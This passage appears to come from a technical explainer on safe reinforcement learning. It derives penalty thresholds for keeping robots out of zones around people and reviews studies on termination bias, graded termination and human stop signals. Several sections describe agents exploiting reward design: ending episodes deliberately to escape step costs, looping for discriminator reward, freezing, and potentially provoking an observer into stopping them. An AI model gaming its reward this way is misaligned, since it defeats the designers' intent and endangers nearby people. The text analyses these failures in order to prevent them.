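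For a robot near people, the equivalents are a bonus for progress towards a goal behind the person and a penalty for braking. Both can look harmless, but they raise the terminating penalty needed to keep the robot out. A designer can avoid much of the problem by ending the episode earlier. Massiani and colleagues advise penalising the first of two unviable states when one leads to the other. In the corridor, this means ending the episode as soon as the robot can no longer stop in time, which reduces $T_f$ to zero. The designer then needs to know the braking distance but doesn't need to predict the robot's whole future.

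The theorem also covers failures that do not end the episode, but the penalty must then be larger to offset whatever the agent can earn afterwards. For the same reason, a light penalty in the room has to exceed 2 per step in the zone, while a terminating penalty can be zero.

### Why a larger penalty is harmless in theory

Once the penalty is above the threshold, an optimal robot that starts in a viable state never fails. It therefore never incurs the penalty, and its return is the same whether the penalty is 10 or 10,000. Raising the penalty further lowers only the value of unviable states, which the robot does not visit.

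This argument needs exact values for each state. A neural network uses the same weights to estimate the values of many states, so a huge penalty on one side of the boundary can distort its estimates on the other. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safe and optimal behaviour in that case. The argument also needs the limit on the time to failure, which holds automatically in a model with finitely many states. In smooth continuous models, failure can often take arbitrarily long, even when the real machine fails quickly.

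The designer also has to know $V_{\min}$, which means knowing how well the robot could do from its worst safe position. A related result needs only the range of the rewards. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives −C at every step for ever. Suppose that an unsafe action leads to such a state within H* steps. At best, the agent collects the maximum reward for H* steps and then −C for ever. By staying safe, it collects at least the minimum reward at every step. Unsafe actions are therefore always worse if

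$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}.$$

In the room, rewards lie between −1 and 20. With H* = 1 and γ = 0.99, C has to exceed about 1.2 per step, which is equivalent to a single penalty of about 121. The robot needs no penalty in this room, but the guarantee requires a large one because it also covers tasks in which approaching the person earns 20 points and every safe step loses one.

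### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also look for a penalty that works whatever the task rewards are, and they allow actions with uncertain outcomes. They call a policy safe if it minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe state from every starting state. Their formula uses two properties of the environment. The first, the diameter D, is the longest expected time to finish an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish.

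The controllability C measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. For each pair of different policies, they take the starting state where this chance differs most, and C is the smallest such difference over all pairs. In their account, C is 1 when actions have certain outcomes and approaches 0 as outcomes become more random. With rewards between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, the reward for entering an unsafe state should be lower than

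$$\bar R=\min\left\{R_{\min},\;(R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\}.$$

The product $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})D$ is the largest difference that task rewards can make over the longest episode. Dividing by C accounts for chance, because a careful policy may only make intrusion less likely. If it lowers the probability of intrusion by 10 percentage points, each unit of penalty improves its expected return by only 0.1 relative to a less careful policy. The penalty then has to be ten times as large as it would if the careful policy prevented an otherwise certain intrusion.

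According to their theorem, if the reward for unsafe states is below this bound, every optimal policy is safe for all task rewards. They claim in the second part that if the reward is above the bound, the optimal policy is unsafe for all task rewards. The room with two routes is a counterexample to this claim. The rewards range from −1 to 20, the detour makes D at least 10, and C cannot be more than 1, so the penalty would have to be at least 21 × 10 = 210 to satisfy the bound. But even with P = 0, the best policy takes the detour and never enters the zone.

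The formula does fit the paper's own small example, in which an agent can step directly into an unsafe state or take two steps to a safe goal. Each step gives a reward of −1 and the goal gives 0, so the safe route totals −2. The penalty must therefore exceed 2, which is what the formula gives when moves are certain. Termination in this example only spares the agent another −1, whereas in the room it takes away a goal worth 20.

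The weaker claim that a penalty must be large to work for every possible task reward is more plausible. Suppose the task in the room paid 20 for each of the two steps that approach the zone, and nothing for the goal. Entering would earn 39 − P and the detour would earn −10, so P would have to exceed 49. A designer who cannot predict the task has to allow for rewards like these, but a far smaller penalty can work when the task is known.

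The definition of controllability also causes a problem. If the robot can pass the person safely on the left or the right, two different policies have exactly the same chance of a safe ending. Taken literally, the definition then makes C equal to 0, and the formula has no finite value, even though the room is easier than before.

The later versions claim less. In a 2024 poster, Nangue Tasse and colleagues define the Minmax penalty as the smallest one that leads to safe optimal policies regardless of the task rewards. They no longer give an exact formula for it, only lower and upper bounds based on diameter and controllability. They also state that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large problems.

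Their practical algorithm needs neither quantity. The agent tracks the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty. In the room, this penalty starts at about 21 once the robot first reaches the goal. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) present this rule as a method that works with any learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

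In the original algorithm, the penalty can rise but never fall, like a Lagrangian multiplier with a budget of zero. Each accidental intrusion can lower the agent's estimates for nearby states, which widens the gap between its highest and lowest estimates and increases the next penalty. The original paper describes this as a way of adapting to random outcomes, and it does make the agent more cautious.

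### When every route carries some risk

Suppose a robot has no step cost, a goal worth 20, and a 10% chance of an intrusion on any route because people move unpredictably. An intrusion ends the episode. The robot reaches the goal nine times in ten, so the expected return from moving is

$$0.9\times 20-0.1P=18-0.1P .$$

Staying put earns 0. Once P exceeds 180, the best policy is to stay put for ever. Roboticists call this freezing, a term that also covers dithering when every way forward looks too risky. For a chance of intrusion q and a goal reward R, the robot freezes when

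$$P>\frac{R(1-q)}{q}.$$

The limit is 1,980 when the chance of intrusion, q, is 1%, and 20 when it is 50%. A designer rarely knows q in advance, and it differs between quiet and busy halls. A penalty of 500 would let this robot work in a quiet hall but keep it from moving wherever q is above about 4%.

The penalty must also be large enough to make the robot choose the less risky route. For example, a task might give a reward of 20 for arriving promptly by the direct route and 12 for arriving late by the detour.

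| Choice | Chance of intrusion | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 30% | 14 − 0.3P |
| Detour | 10% | 10.8 − 0.1P |
| Staying put | 0 | 0 |

The detour is better than the direct route when P is above 16, and better than staying put when P is below 108, so any penalty between those values produces the behaviour the designer wants. If the direct route has only a 12% chance of intrusion, it earns 17.6 − 0.12P, and the robot takes it until P reaches about 147 and stays put above that. No penalty then makes the detour the best choice, because the small difference in risk outweighs the 8 points for promptness only at penalties so high that staying put is better than either route.

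This does not contradict the theorems of Sun and colleagues and Massiani and colleagues, which assume that every action's outcome is certain, so a route is either safe or unsafe. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to hold for uncertain outcomes too if the agent can avoid failure whatever disturbance occurs. If the agent cannot guarantee this from any state, they recommend a limit on risk instead, and they expect penalties for failure to make the resulting policies worse.

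Whether freezing is a mistake depends on whether it prevents intrusions. If a stationary robot never causes an intrusion, staying put is the best policy that satisfies zero tolerance, and an agent trained with a large penalty is right to learn it. The designer made the mistake by requiring zero risk from a robot that cannot do its job without some risk. If people can walk into the robot, even staying put does not meet that requirement.

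Nangue Tasse and colleagues allow for chance, but they assume that a policy that never finishes the episode has an infinitely bad return. With no step cost, waiting forever earns 0, so their theorem does not apply to this robot. Their formula also fails here if all routes have the same 10% risk, because the choice of route then has no effect on the chance of a safe ending, and controllability is zero.

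A learning robot can face this trade-off even in a room where safe routes exist. Suppose it drives along the edge of the zone for four steps, taking a random action one time in ten, and a quarter of those random actions would carry it into the zone. It then enters the zone on about 10% of runs. Some algorithms estimate a route's value from returns that include the effects of random actions, so they rate this route as risky as the crowded room. A large penalty may then teach the robot to stay put, although it could follow the route safely once the random actions stop. It may also teach the robot to keep further from the edge, which designers often prefer.

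### Keeping a distance from the boundary

A penalty at the boundary gives an optimal robot no reason to keep any distance from it. If every move is certain, the robot can drive along the edge of the zone without being penalized. A slipping wheel or a sudden movement by the person would then cause a violation.

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, found that a common technique called entropy regularisation can create some distance. The agent receives a bonus for keeping its choices varied. If π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, the bonus at each step is

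$$\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(s)=-\alpha\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\ln \pi(a\mid s).$$

The factor α, called the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. Designers normally use the bonus to encourage exploration, but it also changes which policy is best.

On a grid with four possible moves, an agent in the open can choose all four equally often, for an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. Next to a forbidden cell, a safe agent has only three moves and can reach at most ln 3, or about 1.10. It therefore loses up to 0.29α of entropy bonus on each step along the edge. This makes the cells next to the edge less attractive and, to a smaller extent, the cells that lead to them. In a grid with a cliff along one side, the most likely path moved further from the cliff as the temperature rose, and the agent took longer to reach its target.

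Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook includes an older version of this experiment. An algorithm that accounted for its own random actions learned a path away from the cliff, while one that assumed perfect future choices learned to walk along the edge.

With the bonus, an agent gives every action some probability, including those that lead to failure, so no finite penalty makes its policy completely safe. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty can push the probability of each action that leads to failure below any chosen level. They also prove that if the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the agent is safe when it always takes its most likely action instead of choosing at random.

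This is a reason to switch off the random choice after training when a robot is near people. If the robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking a certain action at each step, and it spends 1,000 steps in places where that action leads to failure, it has a 63% chance of taking the action there at least once.

The penalty must also grow with the temperature. An action worth Δ less than another is $e^{-\Delta/\alpha}$ times as likely, where α is the temperature. If entering the zone is worth 10 points less than turning away, it is about 0.00005 times as likely at a temperature of 1, but 0.14 times as likely at a temperature of 5. Any fixed penalty will fail to deter the agent if the temperature is high enough. Ending the episode helps because the agent also loses the bonuses it would have collected later.

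A high temperature can bring back the problem of doing too little. Massiani and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopping robot with a penalty of 500 for unhealthy states such as falling, then disturbed its actions during testing. Robots trained at higher temperatures withstood stronger disturbances but hopped more slowly, and some training runs produced a robot that stood still and collected the reward for staying healthy. Massiani and colleagues prove that raising the temperature never reduces the total variety of the best safe policy's choices, measured by discounted entropy. The evidence that this variety also protects against disturbances comes from these experiments and similar ones with a pendulum.

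## Agents that end the episode on purpose, and graded termination

A terminating penalty deters the robot partly by taking away the reward still to come. When the rest of the episode would only lose points, that effect reverses. Suppose the goal in the room with two routes is worth 5 instead of 20. The detour now earns 5 − 10 = −5, while driving into the zone ends the episode on the third step and earns −3 − P. The robot does better in the zone if

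$$-3-P>-5,\quad\text{or}\quad P<2 .$$

With a penalty of 1, a perfectly trained robot therefore drives at the person every time, just to stop losing points.

A longer detour requires a larger penalty. For a detour of N steps and a goal worth R points, the penalty P must exceed N − R − 3. If the goal is worth 5 points, the penalty must exceed 12 points for a 20-step detour and 32 points for a 40-step detour.

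Early in training, a robot can need a much larger penalty than it will need later. Suppose each episode stops after 100 steps and the robot has not yet found the goal. It has lost 100 points whenever it wandered outside the zone and 3 + P points whenever it entered, so entering is the best outcome it has experienced unless P is above 97. This is true even with the original goal reward of 20, for which a fully trained robot needs no penalty. More exploration may correct the mistake, but a robot that ends most episodes after three steps has little chance of finding a goal ten steps away.

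### Survival and termination bias in imitation learning

A detailed account of this problem comes from imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a hand-written reward. One common approach trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the agent's actions from the expert's. Its output D is close to 1 for an action that looks like the expert's and close to 0 for one that does not, and a formula turns D into a reward. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the formula can favour long or short episodes regardless of what the expert did, because these methods implicitly give a reward of zero for everything after the episode ends.

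| Reward formula | Sign | Reward at D = 0.1 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D) | Never negative | 0.11 | Towards lasting longer |
| ln D | Never positive | −2.30 | Towards ending early |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | Either | −2.20 | Towards ending early at the start of training |

The third formula gives mostly negative rewards at first, despite looking balanced, because an untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents commonly end the episode early to avoid further negative rewards instead of learning to imitate the expert.

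The first formula causes the opposite problem. In one of the paper's examples, the expert moves from a first state to a second and then to the goal, while another agent returns to the first state once before finishing. With a fully trained discriminator and γ at 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the looping route earns 2.44, so the agent has a reason to loop.

In one test, the researchers fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, which gave a simulated one-legged hopping robot the same positive reward at every step. The robot reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations, because it had to stay upright to keep collecting reward. The same reward formula failed completely on a simulated robot arm that had to finish its task quickly, even with 600 demonstrations.

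Their remedy assigns a reward to the state after the episode ends, and the discriminator learns this reward from the demonstrations. If the reward is $r_a$ per step, ending the episode is worth $\gamma r_a/(1-\gamma)$. With a γ of 0.99 and an $r_a$ of −0.05, that is about −5. In the room, this would act as a terminating penalty of 5 and keep the robot out. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrators.

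A designer who writes the reward by hand has the advantage of seeing the signs of its terms before training starts. They are still easy to overlook, as in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava grid, where the shaping term rewarded agents for dying.

### Larger penalties, non-negative rewards and survival bonuses

The designer can remove the incentive by raising either the penalty for entry or the return from the rest of the episode. The table compares these remedies in the room with a goal reward of 5, a limit of 100 steps and no discounting.

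| Change to the reward | Detour | Entering the zone | Loitering outside for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (P = 0) | −5 | −3 | −100 |
| P raised to 10 | −5 | −13 | −100 |
| Step cost removed | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Survival bonus of 2 per step | 15 | 3 | 100 |

A larger penalty works if the designer knows how bad the safe alternative can get. A penalty of 10 is more than enough here, but if moving the furniture lengthens the detour to 30 steps, the robot goes back to ending its episodes in the zone. If the designer raises P enough to cover every possible room, the robot may again freeze wherever all routes carry some danger.

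Removing the per-step penalty makes every reward zero or positive, so the robot can no longer gain by ending the episode early. But it also earns 5 whether it arrives after 10 steps or 90, so it has no incentive to hurry. Discounting restores some of that incentive, since at a γ of 0.99 the goal is worth about 4.6 after 10 steps and 2.0 after 90.

The survival bonus is too large in this room because it exceeds the per-step penalty, so the robot earns more by loitering than by taking the detour. If the robot could observe the elapsed time, its best strategy would be to reach the goal on the hundredth step, for 105 points. With no time limit and γ at 0.99, loitering forever is worth 100 points, and the robot never finishes unless the goal is worth more than 99.

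A little algebra explains why. If an episode lasts T steps, a bonus of c per step adds

$$c\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1})=\frac{c}{1-\gamma}-\gamma^{T}\,\frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is a penalty of c/(1 − γ) when the episode ends for any reason. A survival bonus is therefore a terminating penalty that also applies to reaching the goal. A penalty P on the zone alone is more precise, but a survival bonus is better suited to tasks with no goal to reach, such as walking at a commanded speed.

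### Time limits are not failures

Training software also ends episodes because time has run out, which may have nothing to do with the robot's behaviour. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, showed what goes wrong when a learning algorithm treats this as a real ending. Many algorithms keep an estimate $\hat v(s)$ of the return from each state s. After a step with reward r to a new state s′, they move the estimate towards a target y that includes the estimate for s′, a technique called bootstrapping. The correct target is

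$$y=\begin{cases} r & \text{if the environment ended the episode}\\ r+\gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including when time ran out.}\end{cases}$$

The common mistake is to use the first line for time limits too, as if nothing could have followed.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step while it waits outside the zone for a person to move. At a γ of 0.99, waiting indefinitely is worth 100. If episodes last 100 steps and the algorithm treats the time limit as a true termination, waiting is worth 63 at the start of an episode and 1 on the last step. A robot that cannot see the clock learns some value in between and underestimates what it would lose by entering the zone. If the robot instead loses points each step, the algorithm treats running out of time as a way to stop losing them. Subtracting P whenever an episode stops, for any reason, is a further mistake because it penalizes waiting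 until the time limit as much as entering the zone.

The correction had a large effect in Pardo and colleagues' experiments. They trained a simulated hopper in episodes of only 200 steps, and with the corrected target it learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In other runs, with no discounting and no information about the time left in the episode, a hopper learned to stay in place and collect its bonus for staying alive.

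Bootstrapping at the time limit is correct only if the limit exists just to make training convenient. If the task itself has a deadline, the paper recommends adding the remaining time to the state. With a 300-step limit and the remaining time in its state, the hopper learned to throw itself forward just before the end, gaining extra distance because the episode would end before it fell.

A real deadline can therefore weaken a terminating penalty, because little reward remains to lose near the end. In another of the paper's examples, a car in a slow queue gets a reward of 1 for reaching an exit. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car up one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance of doing so, but also a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. With unlimited time and no discounting, the car should stay in the queue, because it will eventually reach the exit without a collision.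 One place from the exit with one step left, it should overtake, because that gives it a better chance of reaching the exit. Queueing would be better at that point only if the terminating penalty were above 3, three times the value of the exit. A delivery robot with a deadline would need a similarly large penalty relative to the value of its delivery.

### Constraints as Terminations, step by step

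An ordinary terminating penalty treats touching the zone's edge the same as driving through its centre. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) proposed a graded form called Constraints as Terminations, in which a violation ends the stream of future reward with a probability that rises with the size of the violation. At each time step, the method works as follows.

1. For each limit i, it measures the violation $c_i^+$, the amount by which the robot exceeds the limit, or zero if it does not. For a zone around a person, this could be the depth of the intrusion in metres.
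2. It divides this by $c_i^{\max}$, a running average of the largest violations in recent batches of experience, and cuts the result off at 1.
3. It multiplies the result by $p_i^{\max}$, the highest termination probability that the designer allows for that limit.
4. It takes the largest value over all limits as the termination probability δ.
5. It multiplies the reward by 1 − δ and gives δ to the learning algorithm in place of the usual yes-or-no signal that the episode has ended.

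The first four steps amount to

$$\delta=\max_i\; p_i^{\max}\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}}\right).$$

The simulated robot carries on moving after a violation, so it can learn to get out of trouble. Only the reward that counts for learning shrinks, by a factor of 1 − δ for the current step and every later one. The agent therefore maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\left(\prod_{k=0}^{t}(1-\delta_k)\right) r_t\right].$$

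Chane-Sane and colleagues divide limits into soft and hard. For a soft limit, the cap $p_i^{\max}$ rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the agent can explore beyond the limit at first but faces stronger pressure to respect it later. For a hard limit, the cap is 1 throughout.

To see the effect of the cap, take the room with no step cost, a goal reward of 20 and γ = 0.95. Suppose the direct route goes 0.3 metres into the zone on the third step and 0.6 metres on the fourth, and the running average of the largest violations is 0.6 metres.

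| Cap | δ on the third and fourth steps | Share of the goal reward that remains | Return on the direct route | Return on the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 and 0.05 | 93% | 14.3 | 12.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 and 0.25 | 66% | 10.2 | 12.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 and 1 | 0% | 0 | 12.6 |

Under the low cap, the best policy still crosses the zone, which lets the robot find the goal. Once the cap passes about 0.13, the best policy is to take the detour. Under a fixed light penalty, a higher goal reward made the robot cross again, but it would not do so here because termination takes a share of the reward instead of a set number of points. The length of the detour still matters, and with a detour of 15 steps, the robot crosses even at a cap of 0.25.

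The running average makes enforcement stricter as behaviour improves. Once the deepest recent intrusions are only 0.3 metres, an intrusion of that depth draws the full cap. But after a few extreme violations, ordinary ones count for less for a while.

Even for a hard limit with a cap of 1, a violation ends all future reward only if it is as large as the running average or if the limit is a yes-or-no condition, such as contact. In the last row of the table, for example, the robot keeps half of its future reward after the third step. A designer who wants every entry into the core of a zone to end all future reward should define entry as a yes-or-no violation rather than measure its depth.

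Because δ is the largest value and not a sum, a second violation at the same moment may add no penalty. When a robot is deep inside the zone, δ is already at its cap, so breaking a soft speed limit there adds no loss, even though speeding is most dangerous close to the person.

### Tests on a walking robot

Chane-Sane and colleagues tested the method on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot whose motors should not exceed a torque of 3 newton metres. The torque limit was soft, while collisions of the knees or body and excessive foot forces counted as hard violations. Counting the limits on each joint and foot separately, the robot had more than 60 constraints. They first compared the methods in simulation on flat ground, with four training runs per method.

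| Method | Reward for following speed commands | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints as Terminations | 682.9 | 0.5% |
| N-P3O, which penalises violations in the training objective | 593.2 | 8% |
| All limits hard, with a cap of 1 | 0 | Not applicable |
| Certain termination at any violation, after Sun and colleagues | 0 | Not applicable |

The two strict versions learned nothing. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot always breaks some limit, so it never receives a reward to learn from. This result depends heavily on the number of limits. A robot with only one zone to avoid spends much of its early training outside that zone, so ending the episode at every violation would not necessarily fail in the same way.

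They then trained policies for rough terrain and tested them on the real robot, making 40 attempts at each of four obstacles. The policies succeeded on 79.4% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. On stairs the robot had to climb sideways, they succeeded on only 42.5%, often because the robot would not go. A second version treated following the speed command as another constraint instead of a reward. It succeeded on 90.6% of attempts overall and 85% at the sideways stairs, but exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time. The researchers suspect that it explored unsafe behaviour more readily to satisfy the task constraint. The limits protected the robot's own hardware, so these trials did not test the method's effect on people.

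In *SoloParkour*, a follow-up project, Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues (2024) gave the same robot a depth camera and harder obstacles. They rewarded speed in the commanded direction, so the reward was negative when the robot moved backwards. To keep total rewards from going negative, they added a survival bonus of 0.5 per step and replaced any total below zero with zero. Moving forward always earns more than standing still, up to the commanded speed, and no finishing line ends the episode, so the bonus does not encourage the robot to stand still. They also took the square root of each violation, which made the method less sensitive to extreme values.

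On successful runs in simulation, the robot mostly exceeded its torque limits less than 4% of the time and its tilt limit less than 10% of the time. Without graded termination in the camera-based stage of training, it got further along the courses but broke the limits far more often. The real robot climbed steps in 85% of trials, leapt gaps in 70% and crawled under obstacles in every trial. It also probably reached the limit on its batteries' electrical current, which the researchers had not anticipated and so had not included, and may have damaged the batteries.

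### When termination shrinks the other penalties

The original method assumes that rewards are never negative. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, explain why this assumption matters. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to reach target positions under lunar gravity. Rewards for such robots usually include penalties for using power or moving jerkily. If the task reward is $r^+$ and the penalty is λψ, graded termination turns the reward for the step into

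$$(1-\delta)(r^+-\lambda\psi)=(1-\delta)\,r^+-(1-\delta)\,\lambda\psi .$$

A violation therefore shrinks the penalty along with the task reward, and at δ = 1 the penalty disappears. High power use tends to come with high torque and speed, which the limits cover, so the penalty is weakest when power use is high.

A violation can then increase the robot's return even if it doesn't shorten the route. In the room with a goal reward of 5 and a reward of −1 per step, the detour earns −5. Suppose the robot instead briefly enters the zone on its first step, with a δ of 0.25, and then follows a detour of the same total length. Every reward shrinks by a quarter, so the robot earns −3.75.

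The proposed fix makes every reward term non-negative. The robot earns exp(−ψ/μ) instead of the penalty −λψ, where μ sets the scale. This is 1 when the robot uses no power, about 0.37 when ψ equals μ, and close to 0 when ψ is much larger. Termination can then never raise the return. SoloParkour achieves the same thing by keeping only the sum of the terms at or above zero, but once the sum reaches zero, further penalties have no effect.

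Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues also argue that their fix preserves the ranking of policies that the power and smoothness terms are meant to produce. This argument is weaker, because during a violation the factor 1 − δ shrinks a bonus for saving power just as it shrinks a penalty for wasting it. At δ = 1, the robot earns nothing either way, so it still has no incentive to save power on that step.

Small violations remain even with the fix, because slightly exceeding a soft limit gives only a small δ, and the best policy exceeds the limit whenever the gain in task reward outweighs it. The researchers therefore describe soft limits as strong preferences and expect some violations. In an ablation, they trained separate policies with some of the limits removed and measured the share of each episode the robot spent beyond each limit on easy terrain.

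| Soft limit | All limits active | This limit removed | All soft limits removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006% | Not tested | 13.92% |
| Body speed | 11.58% | 21.79% | 22.66% |
| Deviation from normal leg posture | 6.45% | 52.91% | 38.60% |
| Foot slipping | 2.52% | Not tested | 4.27% |

The limits clearly change the robot's behaviour, although the table shows only how often the robot exceeds them, not by how much. The ablation varies the limits but not the form of the reward, so the argument for non-negative rewards depends on the algebra.

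Body speed has the highest remaining violation rate because a robot that always obeyed the limit had no time to spare when reaching the farthest targets. The limit was 0.25 metres per second, each episode lasted 10 seconds, and those targets were 2.5 metres away. Robots would also violate a soft limit on distance from people where the task leaves no room or time to go around them.

The robot broke no hard limit in 5,000 episodes. Every episode ran to its full length, so this count includes anything that happened after a soft violation. The result is still compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 6 in 10,000 episodes, and it comes from easy terrain in simulation.

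### An observer who stops the agent

In Constraints as Terminations, the designer knows the limits and computes the termination probability. Near people, a person may instead press a stop button for reasons that nobody has written down. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model this as a Termination Markov decision process. An observer assigns a cost c to each action in each state and keeps a running total, which the agent cannot see. At time step h, the observer ends the episode with probability

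$$\rho\left(\sum_{t=1}^{h}c_t-b\right),\qquad \rho(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where b represents the observer's patience. Costs can be negative, so good behaviour can make up for earlier mistakes.

If b is 6 and each time step in the zone carries a penalty of 2, the chance of a stop per step is about 0.2% before any violation, 1.8% after one, 12% after two and 50% after three. The direct route has two steps in the zone, and the observer stays irritated after the robot leaves the zone. The total chance of a stop before the robot reaches the goal is about one in four.

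The agent's position alone is no longer enough to choose the best action, because a third intrusion is much riskier than a first. Tennenholtz and colleagues show that the current state and the accumulated cost are enough, if the agent can estimate the cost. The agent learns from every step, because a step that doesn't end the episode is also evidence about what the observer dislikes. They prove that the error in an action's estimated cost shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of times the agent has tried it.

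Rewards in this model lie between 0 and 1, so being stopped can never benefit the agent. If each step gave a negative reward, the agent would have a reason to provoke the observer into stopping it.

Their practical method, TermPG, trains three networks to predict stops from the recent history and uses the lowest of their cost estimates. It includes the estimated total cost in the state and discounts future rewards by the estimated chance that the episode continues. They tested it in a driving game that rewarded the agent for overtaking. In one version, a simulated passenger disliked the car collecting coins. In the other, a model based on 512 examples imitated five people who had stopped recorded drives when they felt continual discomfort. The table gives average rewards over five training runs, excluding penalties.

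| Method | Coins to avoid | Model of human passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learning that ignores termination | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Standard learning with a fixed penalty for each stop | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| TermPG with a fixed penalty for each stop | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| TermPG with a penalty for the estimated cost at every step | 6.0 | 11.8 |

Estimating the hidden costs helped more than penalising each stop, and adding penalties to TermPG had mixed effects. A penalty based on the estimated cost gave the best result with the modelled passengers but the worst TermPG result with the coins. Among four small video games tested, a fixed penalty for each stop raised the average score in Space Invaders from 9.7 to 11.8 but lowered it in Breakout from 8.2 to 5.1. The researchers recommend tuning these penalties for each task. The scores measure reward, not how often the observer intervened,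 so a higher score does not necessarily mean that the passenger was more comfortable.

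## Simulated experiments: which agents avoid the zone, and what training costs

The thresholds derived above apply to an agent that has found the best policy for its reward. Training often stops short of that policy, because the agent has explored too little or its neural network has lost something it learned. Six studies published between 2016 and 2023 show how this affects simulated agents near a forbidden zone. They build on learning algorithms from 2018 or earlier, so their success rates are a poor guide to what a designer could achieve now. Their comparisons are more useful, because they show how changes to the penalty, the termination rule or the algorithm affected behaviour.

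### Penalty size when every violation ends the episode

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested different penalty sizes on a small grid with a goal, a wall and a patch of lava. The agent earned 1 point at the goal and lost 0.1 points per time step. A quarter of the time, a random action replaced the one it had chosen. Touching the lava always ended the episode, and the researchers varied the penalty from 0 to 5. They trained agents for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 70 runs.

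Agents with small penalties learned policies that ended in the lava, while those with large penalties took longer to settle on a policy. The adaptive Minmax rule, which sets the penalty from the agent's own value estimates, struck a good balance between avoiding the lava and settling on a policy quickly. The negative reward for each step probably explains why termination alone didn't keep agents out of the lava. Over more than ten steps, these negative rewards outweigh the reward for reaching the goal, so an agent facing a long way round may lose less by ending the episode in the lava.

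The researchers also varied how often the agent took random actions. When it took none, a relatively small penalty kept failures to a minimum. When random actions were more frequent, the adaptive rule set a larger penalty, but the failure rate still rose. The agent started next to the lava, so a random action could carry it in before it had moved away, whatever the penalty.

Their harder test used the modified Safety Gym task, in which a collision ends the episode with a reward of −1. A simple robot drives to a goal among hazards, and the goal moves to a new place each time the robot reaches it. The robot earns reward for getting closer as well as for arriving, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. The researchers trained it ten times with each of four methods:

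- TRPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy
- TRPO with a Lagrangian multiplier
- Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which also tries to keep the expected cost of each new policy within a budget
- TRPO with the Minmax penalty

The budget was set to zero, the value that had worked best, for the two methods that use one. The first three methods all earned high returns and collided often. Their episodes were short because the robots had learned to collect reward quickly on paths likely to end in a collision. The Minmax penalty greatly reduced collisions, but it also lowered returns.

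This seems to conflict with the room with two routes, where termination keeps the robot out even without a penalty. A robot that avoided every hazard could collect one goal after another, so it should lose far more than 1 point by colliding. However, termination only takes away the reward that the robot would have collected under its current policy. A half-trained robot that is likely to hit the next hazard loses little by hitting this one, and it is rewarded immediately for driving straight at the goal. A large explicit penalty deters the robot even while its policy is poor. This probably explains the result, though the experiment did not test it separately.

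The adaptive penalty also made the robots very cautious, which Nangue Tasse and colleagues attribute to treating every unsafe state as equally bad. In five runs of a simpler task with one large hazard, adding random actions had little effect on the failure rate.

Sun and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied the penalty for termination in two Safety Gym tasks and in the task with apples and bombs. Larger penalties led to fewer violations and slightly lower returns. The agents kept getting more cautious as the penalty rose, although in theory raising it above the threshold changes nothing.

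### Penalising the approach to a boundary

A designer can also start penalising the agent before it reaches the boundary. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) tested this on four tasks where crossing a boundary ended the episode.

| Tasks | What the agent controls | Task reward | Penalty near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in one or three dimensions | Velocity | Up to 1 per step for staying close to a target that moves every 2 seconds | 1 |
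| Spaceship in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena | Thrust | 1,000 on reaching the target, otherwise nothing | 1,000 |

The ball had to stay inside a region 1 unit wide, the same width as the corridor. The researchers tried six margins, from 0.08 to 0.23 units, and trained the agent ten times with each. After every training episode, they ran a test episode and recorded whether it ended at the boundary.

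With every margin, a significant share of the test episodes ended in a violation. Wider margins were not consistently better or worse, and the best width differed from task to task. One reason may be that the widest margin overlapped the area where targets could appear, which ran from 0.2 to 0.8 on each axis. At a margin of 0.23, 10% of the targets in one dimension and 27% in three lay within the margin, so the ball was penalized even when it sat exactly on them.

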